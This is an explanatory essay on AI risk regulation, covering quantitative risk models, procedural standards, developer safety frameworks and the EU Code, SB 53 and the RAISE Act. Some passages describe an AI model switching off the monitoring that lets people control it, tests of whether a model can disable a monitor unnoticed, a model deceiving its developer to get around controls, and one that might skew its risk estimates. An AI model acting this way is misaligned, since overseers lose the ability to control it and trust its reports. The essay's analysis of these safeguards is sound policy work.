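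In seven of the nine risk models, expected loss was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI, and it rose most for amateur phishing. It fell in the other two, which covered state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude wrote that AI tools of the time would get in the way of skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues noticed that Claude's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. The baseline ranges included a few very high values that pulled up the average, and the new ranges left these out. Some of the apparent fall in risk therefore probably came from how the ranges were drawn.

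The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the losses, than about the probability that a step would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. The number of attackers also overturned the decision in the fraud example. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. The team also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some outliers were about as confident as everyone else.

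The risk models assume that criminals can use an AI system's full abilities despite its safeguards, and that defenders do not respond with new measures. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The method also handles rare, enormous losses badly, which probably lowers the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and recommend them only for comparisons, such as comparing the steps of an attack to see which one defenders should work on first.

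### Simulated experts

For the small-business scenario, Claude's probability estimates differed from the human ones by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as Claude's. The other eight risk models rest on Claude's estimates alone, so their results may be too low by a similar factor.

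Claude's five invented experts also agreed with one another more than the nine people did, which could easily be mistaken for greater certainty. A later study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), found the same pattern on a much broader question, the risk of human extinction from AI. It compared AI models' estimates with the answers of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of AI models gave figures between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. More recently released models agreed even more closely. Nobody knows the right answer, so the narrow range is little evidence of accuracy, and AI models that learned from similar text may share the same errors.

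*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also raises a concern about circularity, since the systems supplying the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. A more capable model might even skew its answers if it recognised what they were for. Still, people who know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity are scarce, and simulated experts can produce thousands of estimates cheaply. They seem most useful for drafting estimates that human experts then correct, particularly estimates of numbers of attackers or sums of money.

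### Biology, where the record is thinner

Cybersecurity experts can consult decades of breach reports. Anterola and colleagues point out that experts on biological weapons have no such database and must reason about attacks that have never happened. Estimates of harm from biological weapons therefore depend more on these experts' judgments of how much an AI model helps.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The forecast therefore ties a specific test result to a rise in expected deaths from 300 to 1,500 a year.

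The experts and forecasters did not expect AI to reach such abilities until 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists within months of the survey. If that result is taken at face value, the median expert's higher risk estimate of 1.5% already applied. A test result could quickly show that the 2030 forecast was wrong, but no comparable result can show whether 1.5% was a good estimate of the risk.

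Forecasters can, however, check some of the steps between test results and harm. When the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they also stated in advance how each possible result would change their estimates of the danger, which makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result afterwards. One of SaferAI's risk models implies that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, certain criminal groups will each launch many more ransomware attacks, enough for security firms to notice. This prediction can be tested, because something in the model is wrong if the increase doesn't happen.

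### The charge of false precision

Many people suspect that such figures are only guesses made to look precise. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a workshop of 22 experts where participants warned that adding detail to a risk model can create "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. Small changes in the assumptions can also produce large changes in the result. Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against past catastrophes, the way insurers can check a flood model against past floods.

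Part of the problem is that the factors may depend on one another. A risk model with five factors has ten pairs that might be linked, and one with ten factors has 45. Most current risk models treat the factors as independent because estimating every link would require still more guesses. In the fraud example, this assumption could understate the expected loss. Suppose that, with AI, the number of fraudsters is equally likely to be 500 or 1,500, and the share of messages that lead to a payment is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.05%. The averages are 1,000 fraudsters and 0.03%, as in the table, and if the two vary independently, the expected loss is still $6 million. But a higher success rate makes fraud more profitable and may attract more fraudsters. If the two rise and fall together, the expected loss is $8 million.

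A critic commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post in which SaferAI presented its work, argued that if experts agree on narrow questions but disagree about the total risk, they must disagree about how the answers combine. Asking them only the narrow questions hides this disagreement, he said, because the organisers decide how to combine the answers. He would ask experts directly how much damage they expect, so that they could allow for things the formula leaves out, such as defenders spending more as their losses grow.

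Some researchers ask experts about the total harm directly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 types of AI risk might be over five years. But SaferAI replied to its critic that experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, and that broad questions make this worse because each expert may picture a different attack. A single figure also doesn't show which step is responsible for the risk. SaferAI cited older research that found people made better estimates when they broke a problem into parts, but conceded that its formula might lose the accuracy gained by asking narrow questions. It hopes to compare the two methods, which seems the right test. A large gap between their answers would be a reason to distrust both.

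Estimating harm, like setting a limit on it, involves judgement whether or not anyone writes that judgement down. In the fraud example, a reader who doubts the figure of 1,000 fraudsters can dispute it and see how a different figure would change the estimate, which is impossible when a company only calls the risk "low".

The history of nuclear safety gives some support to this view. When the 1975 reactor study began, one adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the result, and the NRC partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had found that much of the danger came from apparently minor events rather than the dramatic failures that had worried regulators. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 developed in much the same way. Although the study's probabilities were disputed, it had correctly identified an important source of danger.

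This precedent supports using risk models to find weak points more than it supports using them to decide whether an AI model's risk is within a limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that two risk models can disagree widely about the total damage and still rank safeguards in the same order. Checking a risk against a limit, however, requires a cautious upper estimate of the whole risk. Most current methods cover only selected scenarios and leave out events nobody has imagined, so their totals are closer to a lower estimate. A total above the limit is therefore a stronger reason to hold an AI model back than a total below it is to release one.

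Analysts can also avoid claiming more precision than they have. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI, sort likelihoods and harms into broad bands that may each span a factor of ten or more. The EU's code of practice is more flexible. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, it accepts a score, a matrix of likelihood and severity, or a full probability distribution, and lets developers express their estimates in words as well as numbers. This flexibility suits the state of the evidence, but two companies can assess the same danger and produce results that can't be compared.

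## Procedural standards and the case for them

When nobody can produce a risk estimate reliable enough to enforce, a regulator can still require a company to look for hazards and control them. Management-based regulation prescribes a cycle for this, which Coglianese and Crum describe with the management formula "plan-do-check-act". The company identifies what could go wrong, plans controls, implements them and monitors the results. It keeps records, submits them to an audit, and revises the plan when it learns something or the technology changes.

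One of their examples helps show what each step is for. In 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the street at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her as a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. The human driver, who was supposed to take over in such a case, was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night, which could have prevented the death. The table is based on a hypothetical law that requires such a plan.

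| Step | What an inspector can check | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | Whether the list includes people crossing in the dark, and who drew it up | Hazards that nobody thought of, or that someone left out |
| Plan controls | Whether each hazard has a control and a person responsible for it | Whether a bored driver can really react in time |
| Carry them out | Training records, shift rosters, logs of night tests | What drivers do when nobody is watching |
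| Monitor | Reports of near misses, and how often drivers took over | Near misses that nobody noticed or reported |
| Document | Whether the records are complete, dated and consistent | Doubts that staff raised and nobody wrote down |
| Submit to audit | The auditor's access, expertise and ties to the company | Anything outside the scope of the audit |
| Revise | Whether the plan changed after an incident | Whether the change made the car safer |

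An inspector can usually confirm that the work was done, but judging its quality takes much more knowledge, sometimes nearly as much as the company's own engineers have. A regulator that wants to do more than check files therefore needs money and specialist staff, perhaps more than it would need to enforce a simple limit.

### Why Coglianese and Crum doubt fixed limits

In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare a general-purpose AI model to a Swiss army knife. A regulator can write detailed rules for a surgeon's scalpel because everyone knows what it is for, but nobody can list everything people will do with a Swiss army knife. An AI model has far more uses, including some that surprise its developer, and the possible harms vary with the uses. A model that invents court cases is a nuisance to an experienced lawyer, who will probably notice, but a serious danger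 to a prisoner representing himself.

The models also differ in design and training data, and developers keep changing them. Regulation generalises, which is easiest when the things it covers are alike, stay the same and cause problems in ways people understand. Coglianese and Crum think AI meets none of these conditions. They add that developers know more about their models than regulators do, and that a blunt rule can backfire. If a regulator bans the use of race as a variable, for example, a model can still discriminate by postcode, and the ban may prevent the developer from detecting this.

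Performance standards usually avoid this kind of rigidity by leaving the means open. Coglianese and Crum accept them for known, well-defined problems, but doubt they can do much to govern a general-purpose model. They imagine a restaurant that uses one to take orders. A regulator could set a standard for the accuracy of those orders, but if the restaurant then lets the same model answer questions about allergens, where a mistake could kill someone, the standard no longer covers the main danger. Even for a problem the regulator foresaw, somebody must be able to test whether the model complies, which may be very difficult.

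They have different doubts about liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes. Its great advantage is that nobody has to predict or define the harm beforehand. But it applies only once someone has been hurt, and the victim may struggle to show who was responsible. Those responsible could include the developer, the supplier of the training data, the firm that built the model into a product, and the user. Courts often ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen, which is hard to judge for software that solves problems in ways its makers did not intend. Very strict liability could also discourage useful products.

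Management-based regulation handles variety better because each company plans for its own models and uses. Coglianese and Crum call it arguably the only strategy equipped for the task, though they would still combine it with others. They say companies are better placed than regulators to find and monitor problems, but only "assuming they have the right incentives".

### Whether the argument holds for a few severe hazards

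Most of this argument is about AI as a whole, while rules for frontier models tend to focus on a few dangers, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. A regulator who wants to limit a model's help with biological weapons doesn't need to foresee how restaurants will use it. Coglianese and Crum allow for such rules. They think a regulation might, for example, require a chatbot to give crisis line information when a user asks how to self-harm.

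Their other points are sound to different degrees. Fixed limits do go out of date quickly, since a model can become more dangerous when someone gives it better tools or a larger computing budget. Testing for compliance is also hard, because it takes many clean trials to show that a failure is rare. A hazard can also be well defined without being measurable, as Anterola and colleagues found with biological weapons.

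The case for trusting companies' own management gets weaker as the potential harm gets worse. Companies' advantage in knowledge is only partial, since governments know more about terrorists and hostile states. AI developers also have worse incentives than a juice maker, which would soon lose its customers if its product poisoned them. An AI developer would keep the profits from an early release but bear only a small part of the cost of an epidemic, and no court could make it pay the rest, because no company has that much money. The cycle also relies mainly on learning from failures, which is a poor way to deal with a disaster that must not happen even once.

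Coglianese and Crum therefore make a good case against governing all of AI with numerical limits, but a much weaker one against a few limits on severe hazards. The variety of AI's other uses is no reason to forgo such a limit where one is feasible, as it may be for hacking.

### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The best-known American procedure for AI is the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that specialises in measurement. The framework divides the work into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets policies and assigns responsibilities. Under "map", it describes what an AI system is for, whom it may affect and what could go wrong. Under "measure", it tracks the risks through tests and other methods. Under "manage", it decides which risks to treat first and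 how.

Under NIST's guidance, a risk can be taken seriously even if it isn't measured. NIST asks organisations to start with the most significant risks and to document those they cannot or will not measure. Where no suitable metric exists, it asks them to consider other ways of tracking the risk. It also points out that a risk nobody can measure may be high or low.

Suppose a developer worries that its chatbot makes some users dependent on it over many months, but has no test for this. A rule based only on test scores would not cover this risk. Under NIST's framework, the developer would record the risk and might track it through user complaints and interviews. An auditor could later ask what the interviews had found. But NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. It advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system that poses catastrophic risks until they can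 manage those risks. Since the framework is voluntary, the developer decides whether its system has reached that level of risk.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for a similar cycle, and an outside body can certify that an organisation meets them. The organisation first decides which activities the policies and procedures of its "AI management system" will cover. It sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks, and considers how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. It then chooses controls, compares them with a reference list in an annex, and justifies leaving out any on the list. Internal audits and reviews by senior managers follow, and the organisation must correct the faults they find.

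A certificate means that an auditor examined an organisation's AI management system and found that it met the standard within the stated scope. It does not mean that any particular AI model is safe. Each organisation sets its own risk criteria, so two certified companies can accept very different levels of danger. A company could also limit the scope to its management of a customer-service product and leave out the laboratory that trains its next model. A customer can therefore learn something from the certificate about whether somebody is in charge of AI risk, but a regulator can learn very little from it about whether a model could help build a weapon.

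### Compliance on paper

The main objection to procedural standards is that a company can comply with all of them while the risk stays the same. Coglianese and Crum concede that without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions" when they produce their analyses and plans. Such compliance is hard to study because a risk assessment written for show can look much like a sincere one.

Under the 2025 version of its safety framework, Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the company had followed every step without assessing whether the steps had made its models safe. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can decide without the group's participation. Both examples come from *Evaluating AI Providers'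 Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

A procedure can also fail to serve its purpose if it is carried out too late. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that some external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use" of a model. Such tests can still protect the public if they come before release, but they cannot prevent harm during the internal use that precedes them, for instance if the model misuses its access to the company's computers. A checklist that records only whether external testing took place would not reveal the delay.

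These cases show how companies can follow procedures without providing protection. They don't show how often this happens, or that the companies acted in bad faith.

### How developers' frameworks score

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on the procedures that developers promise. It scores twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which SaferAI derived from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". On how often to run evaluations, for example, Anthropic received 100% because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computation that would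 trigger new tests, while seven companies received 10% or less.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The most common gaps were basic. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and none scored above 10%. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The median score for safeguards against losing control of an AI system was 6%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and most had no senior executive dedicated to risk.

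The frameworks look worse when judged on whether their thresholds are quantitative than on whether they have thresholds at all. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. SaferAI assessed whether the thresholds were quantitative, and eight companies scored 10% or less. A regulator that required every developer to "have thresholds" would find most of them already compliant.

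A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would reach 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. SaferAI attributes this gap to the fact that companies can copy the use of risk officers and audit committees from banks or airlines, while good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. This seems plausible, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes that procedures will avoid the difficulty of measurement, because a company that follows a procedure must still decide how much risk is acceptable and whether its safeguards keep the risk below that level.

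The scores also have weaknesses. SaferAI judged documents, so a careful company that publishes little would score lower than one that writes well and does nothing. Amazon received the highest score for protecting its models from theft, 74%, largely because it described its security over nearly three pages. SaferAI also discloses that it helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The ranking also depends on which evidence is considered. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, but did worse in two assessments that also considered what the companies do outside their frameworks. The percentages are more useful for finding gaps than for deciding which company is safest.

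Procedural standards also make it easier to notice when a company weakens a commitment. In February 2025 xAI wrote that it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but by August it wrote only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of AI research, from one of its thresholds, and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". The companies may have had good reasons for these changes, but neither explained them clearly, and either could fully comply with its new framework while doing less than before.

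In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published grades for AI companies' safety frameworks, using SaferAI's indicators but its own panel of experts. Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The other four companies it examined had published no framework. The grades can't be compared with SaferAI's percentages, so they don't show whether the frameworks had improved. The panel repeated earlier criticisms that thresholds were rarely quantitative and that few companies gave anyone independent the power to stop a release. It also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

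### Evidence from other industries, and the replies

Management-based regulation has reduced harm in other fields. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2007 study by Bennear, which found less toxic air pollution in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it. They also cite Minor and Parrett (2017), who found that foodborne illness fell after a federal rule made juice producers adopt HACCP, a food-safety procedure. These studies are evidence that planning duties can change what companies do as well as what they write down.

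It transfers only partly to AI. The juice rule was not purely procedural, because it generally required producers to reduce the most resistant relevant germ by a factor of 100,000, and that numerical target may explain some of its success. Researchers could also check whether the two rules worked by counting illnesses and estimating pollution. A government could do the same for common AI harms, for instance by comparing fraud losses before and after it required developers to plan against fraud. But an AI-assisted epidemic would give researchers nothing to count until it was too late, so nobody could tell beforehand whether a procedure for preventing one worked.

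Defenders of procedures reply that companies can evade numerical limits too, by training a model to do well on the test, so the fair comparison is between two imperfect kinds of rule. Coglianese and Crum want oversight to tighten when a system has caused trouble before or could do great harm. A regulator might then demand more frequent monitoring or require its approval of the company's plan. Coglianese and Crum also point to the system through which people can anonymously report dangerous behaviour by airline pilots. A similar system for AI could reveal doubts that are missing from a company's records, which is probably the most direct answer to paper compliance.

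Penalties are a less certain remedy. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Such fines also give developers a reason to promise less, or to write "may" instead of "will". A law that sets minimum contents for every framework would reduce that incentive.

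Some of those contents could be fixed duties that an inspector can easily verify. A rule might set a date for each evaluation, require external tests before staff use a model widely, and name a person who can stop a release. It could also let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference from the company. None of the twelve frameworks SaferAI examined contained that last commitment.

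## How current laws combine numbers and procedures

Some rules already contain duties like these. A developer that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (the Code) agrees not to delay outside evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. All three contain exact figures, but none sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Most of the figures determine which companies the rules cover, how quickly a company must report an incident and how large a fine it risks.

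### Compute as a legal trigger

The EU's AI Act, the law behind the Code, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply above 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many. Both American laws count the operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of adjusting a model after its first training run. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the American threshold.

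A fixed compute threshold can come to cover too many models. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. A fixed threshold can also miss smaller models that developers trained more efficiently. The Carnegie Endowment reports this objection from the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

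The laws offer partial remedies. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update SB 53's definitions. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover its model. That favours compute, since nobody can test a model's capabilities before it is trained.

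The American laws add a second threshold, annual revenue above $500 million. A developer below it does not need a safety framework, but must still publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report serious incidents. Only developers above the threshold can be fined for breaking these duties, so a smaller company that ignores them risks much less.

### The EU Code, step by step

Developers can choose whether to follow the Code, but they must still meet the AI Act's duties. The European Commission (2025) says that developers of the most advanced models can rely on the Code's safety chapter to comply with those duties. The chapter itself (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

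A signatory first identifies risks. It must always assess four "specified" ones: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, using a list of examples that includes major accidents, public mental health and the concentration of power. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

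The developer then sets risk tiers, which are the Code's measurable criteria. It must define each tier by what a model can do, though it may add the model's tendencies or a risk estimate. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. In an invented example for hacking, a developer might set the first tier at breaking into a poorly defended small business and the second at completing a long attack on a corporate network. The developer must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and forecast when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

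Next it gathers evidence and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. It may express the estimate in words, but the Code sets stricter requirements for the tests behind it. Testers must get at least as much ability out of the model as the relevant criminals could. They also need enough time, and under the Code 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The tests must have "external validity", meaning the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test.

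When the developer compares the evidence with its tiers, it must leave a safety margin for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The Code does not specify how large this margin must be.

Finally, the developer decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If so, it may proceed with developing, selling or using the model. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. By the time the model reaches the market, the developer must normally send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report that justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

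The developer chooses how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges this but argues that fixing tiers beforehand stops a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. This is only partly true, because a signatory may update its framework as long as it records what changed and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. It could therefore raise a tier shortly before a launch but would have to justify the change to a regulator.

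### Risks that capability tiers do not suit

The Code lets a developer replace tiers with "other appropriate" criteria if tiers are unsuitable for the risk and the risk is not one of the four the Code specifies. For instance, a company worried about its model's effect on public mental health could commit to limiting long conversations if a panel of psychiatrists found signs of growing dependence. Such criteria don't have to be measurable, but the company must write them down, justify them and apply them with a safety margin, so it can't ignore a risk just because there is no test for it.

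The four specified risks have no such alternative, however poor the tests are. Every signatory must therefore define a measurable tier for biological weapons, the danger for which Anterola and colleagues could not support any number. The rule prevents a company from declaring its most serious risks unmeasurable and relying on its own judgement. It also encourages companies to choose a tier because they can measure it, even if the tier has little to do with the harm.

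### Outside evaluators and the exemptions

Independent outsiders must also test the model before release, unless one of two exemptions applies.

The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been through the whole process or been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known feature that would materially raise the risk. This exemption makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing product.

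The second exemption applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The search must start early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If it fails, the developer may go ahead without evaluators, but must treat the missing tests as an added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Since the developer also decides how much that uncertainty matters, using the exemption could have little consequence for it. Evaluators are scarce enough to make some exemption necessary, but the AI Office would need to check how seriously the developer had searched.

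### California's SB 53

SB 53, whose full text appears on GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) page, defines a catastrophe partly by a minimum toll of deaths, injuries or property damage from a single incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

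The definition excludes information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is a foundation model. A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives similar answers. Companies differ on which baseline to use, but the statute settles the question, at least for this purpose.

A large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the company's own use of its models. The company must explain how it defines its thresholds, but the thresholds need not be measurable. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could no longer replace "will" with "may" without publicly explaining why.

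With each new frontier model, a large developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments and states the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

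Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek fines when a company breaches its own framework, fails to report, or makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law does not prohibit a company from releasing a model whose risk is too high, though the company's own framework may.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act closer to SB 53, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment cut them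 to $1 million and $3 million.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and its ten framework topics almost word for word. Where it differs, it is mostly stricter. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe so. A new state office can write further reporting rules, so New York can ask for more information without passing another law.

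A large developer must also file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts, and renew it at least every two years. Without one, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This is the act's only ban on a model, so a developer that files on time can release a model at any level of risk its own framework allows.

The table shows what each set of rules uses numbers for and what it uses procedures for. The EU row includes the parts of the AI Act that give the Code its force.

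| | Fixed as a number | Required as a procedure | Left to the developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Code** | 10²⁵ operations; first incident reports within 2 to 15 days; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Identify risks, set tiers, test, estimate, apply a margin, use outside evaluators, report to the AI Office | Where each tier lies, how wide the margin is, how much risk is acceptable |
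| **SB 53** | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue; over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; 15 days or 24 hours to report; $1 million fines | Publish, follow and review a framework; summarise assessments; report incidents | Which risks are "foreseeable and material", what the thresholds are, whether to release |
| **RAISE Act** | The same triggers and harms; 72 or 24 hours to report; fines of $1 million, then $3 million | The same, in more detail, plus a disclosure statement | The same as SB 53 |

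### One model under all three

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion has used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that will run other firms' computer systems. Some of the company's engineers worry that the model might switch off the monitoring that lets people control it after months of work with wide access. If that happened across a chain of hospitals, hundreds of patients could die. The company has run 300 tests of a few hours each, and the model never interfered with the monitoring. At best, these results show that the failure rate is no more than about 1% per test. No existing test shows what the model would do over months.

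Under the EU Code, loss of control is a specified risk, so a company must set a measurable tier for it. Suppose the company uses a stand-in, the share of trials in which the model, when told to try, can disable a monitor unnoticed. It sets the tier at 20% and halves this to 10% as a safety margin. The model succeeds in 4% of trials, well below the limit. The company must still explain to the AI Office why staying below the tier keeps the risk acceptable, and why tests that last hours are a guide to months of use. A careful company might conclude that no margin covers that gap and restrict the model to short tasks. Since a careless company might instead write a confident explanation and release the model, the AI Office would have to judge whether the explanation is sound.

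In California, the company must first decide whether the danger is "foreseeable and material". Its engineers have foreseen it, but without an estimate, it is harder to decide whether the danger is material. If the company decides that it is, its framework could leave the assessment to a panel of five experts and require no test score. The company must then follow that procedure and publish a summary of the panel's findings. It could release the model even if the panel was worried, unless its framework said otherwise. New York will require much the same from January 2027, with a more detailed framework.

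The company could base its paperwork on METR's (2025) sample framework. The sample draws mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, so one document may meet many of the requirements of both. METR warned that it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels.

Suppose the model does switch off a customer's monitoring and causes $200 million in damage, but injures nobody. Under the EU Code, the developer must report serious harm to property within 15 days, or within five if the event is a serious cybersecurity breach. In California and New York, the developer may have nothing to report, because loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold. The incident might still qualify if the model deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this showed a materially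 higher risk of catastrophe, which the developer would be the first to judge.

The EU's maximum penalty, 3% of turnover, would be $60 million for this company, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

If the engineers had worried instead that the model would slowly damage the mental health of millions of users, the laws would differ even more. The EU Code would let the company use criteria other than tiers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably not apply to that risk, because the harm would not come from a single incident.

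### The position in December 2026

The EU's rules are in force, and the Commission has begun to use them. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while the drafters of the safety chapter had called for an AI safety unit of 100.

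The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A month later Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Requests and warnings are much weaker than a fine or a recall, so nobody yet knows whether the AI Office would reject a developer's choice of tiers.

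SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that developers have been able to register since 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a team to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that the Illinois law, which dates from mid-2026, adds some requirements of its own.

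The federal government opposes such laws. The IAPP describes a White House order that seeks to limit them through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but a court or Congress could override a state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nevertheless describes an emerging consensus, at least among the states, on requiring developers to publish and implement safety frameworks.

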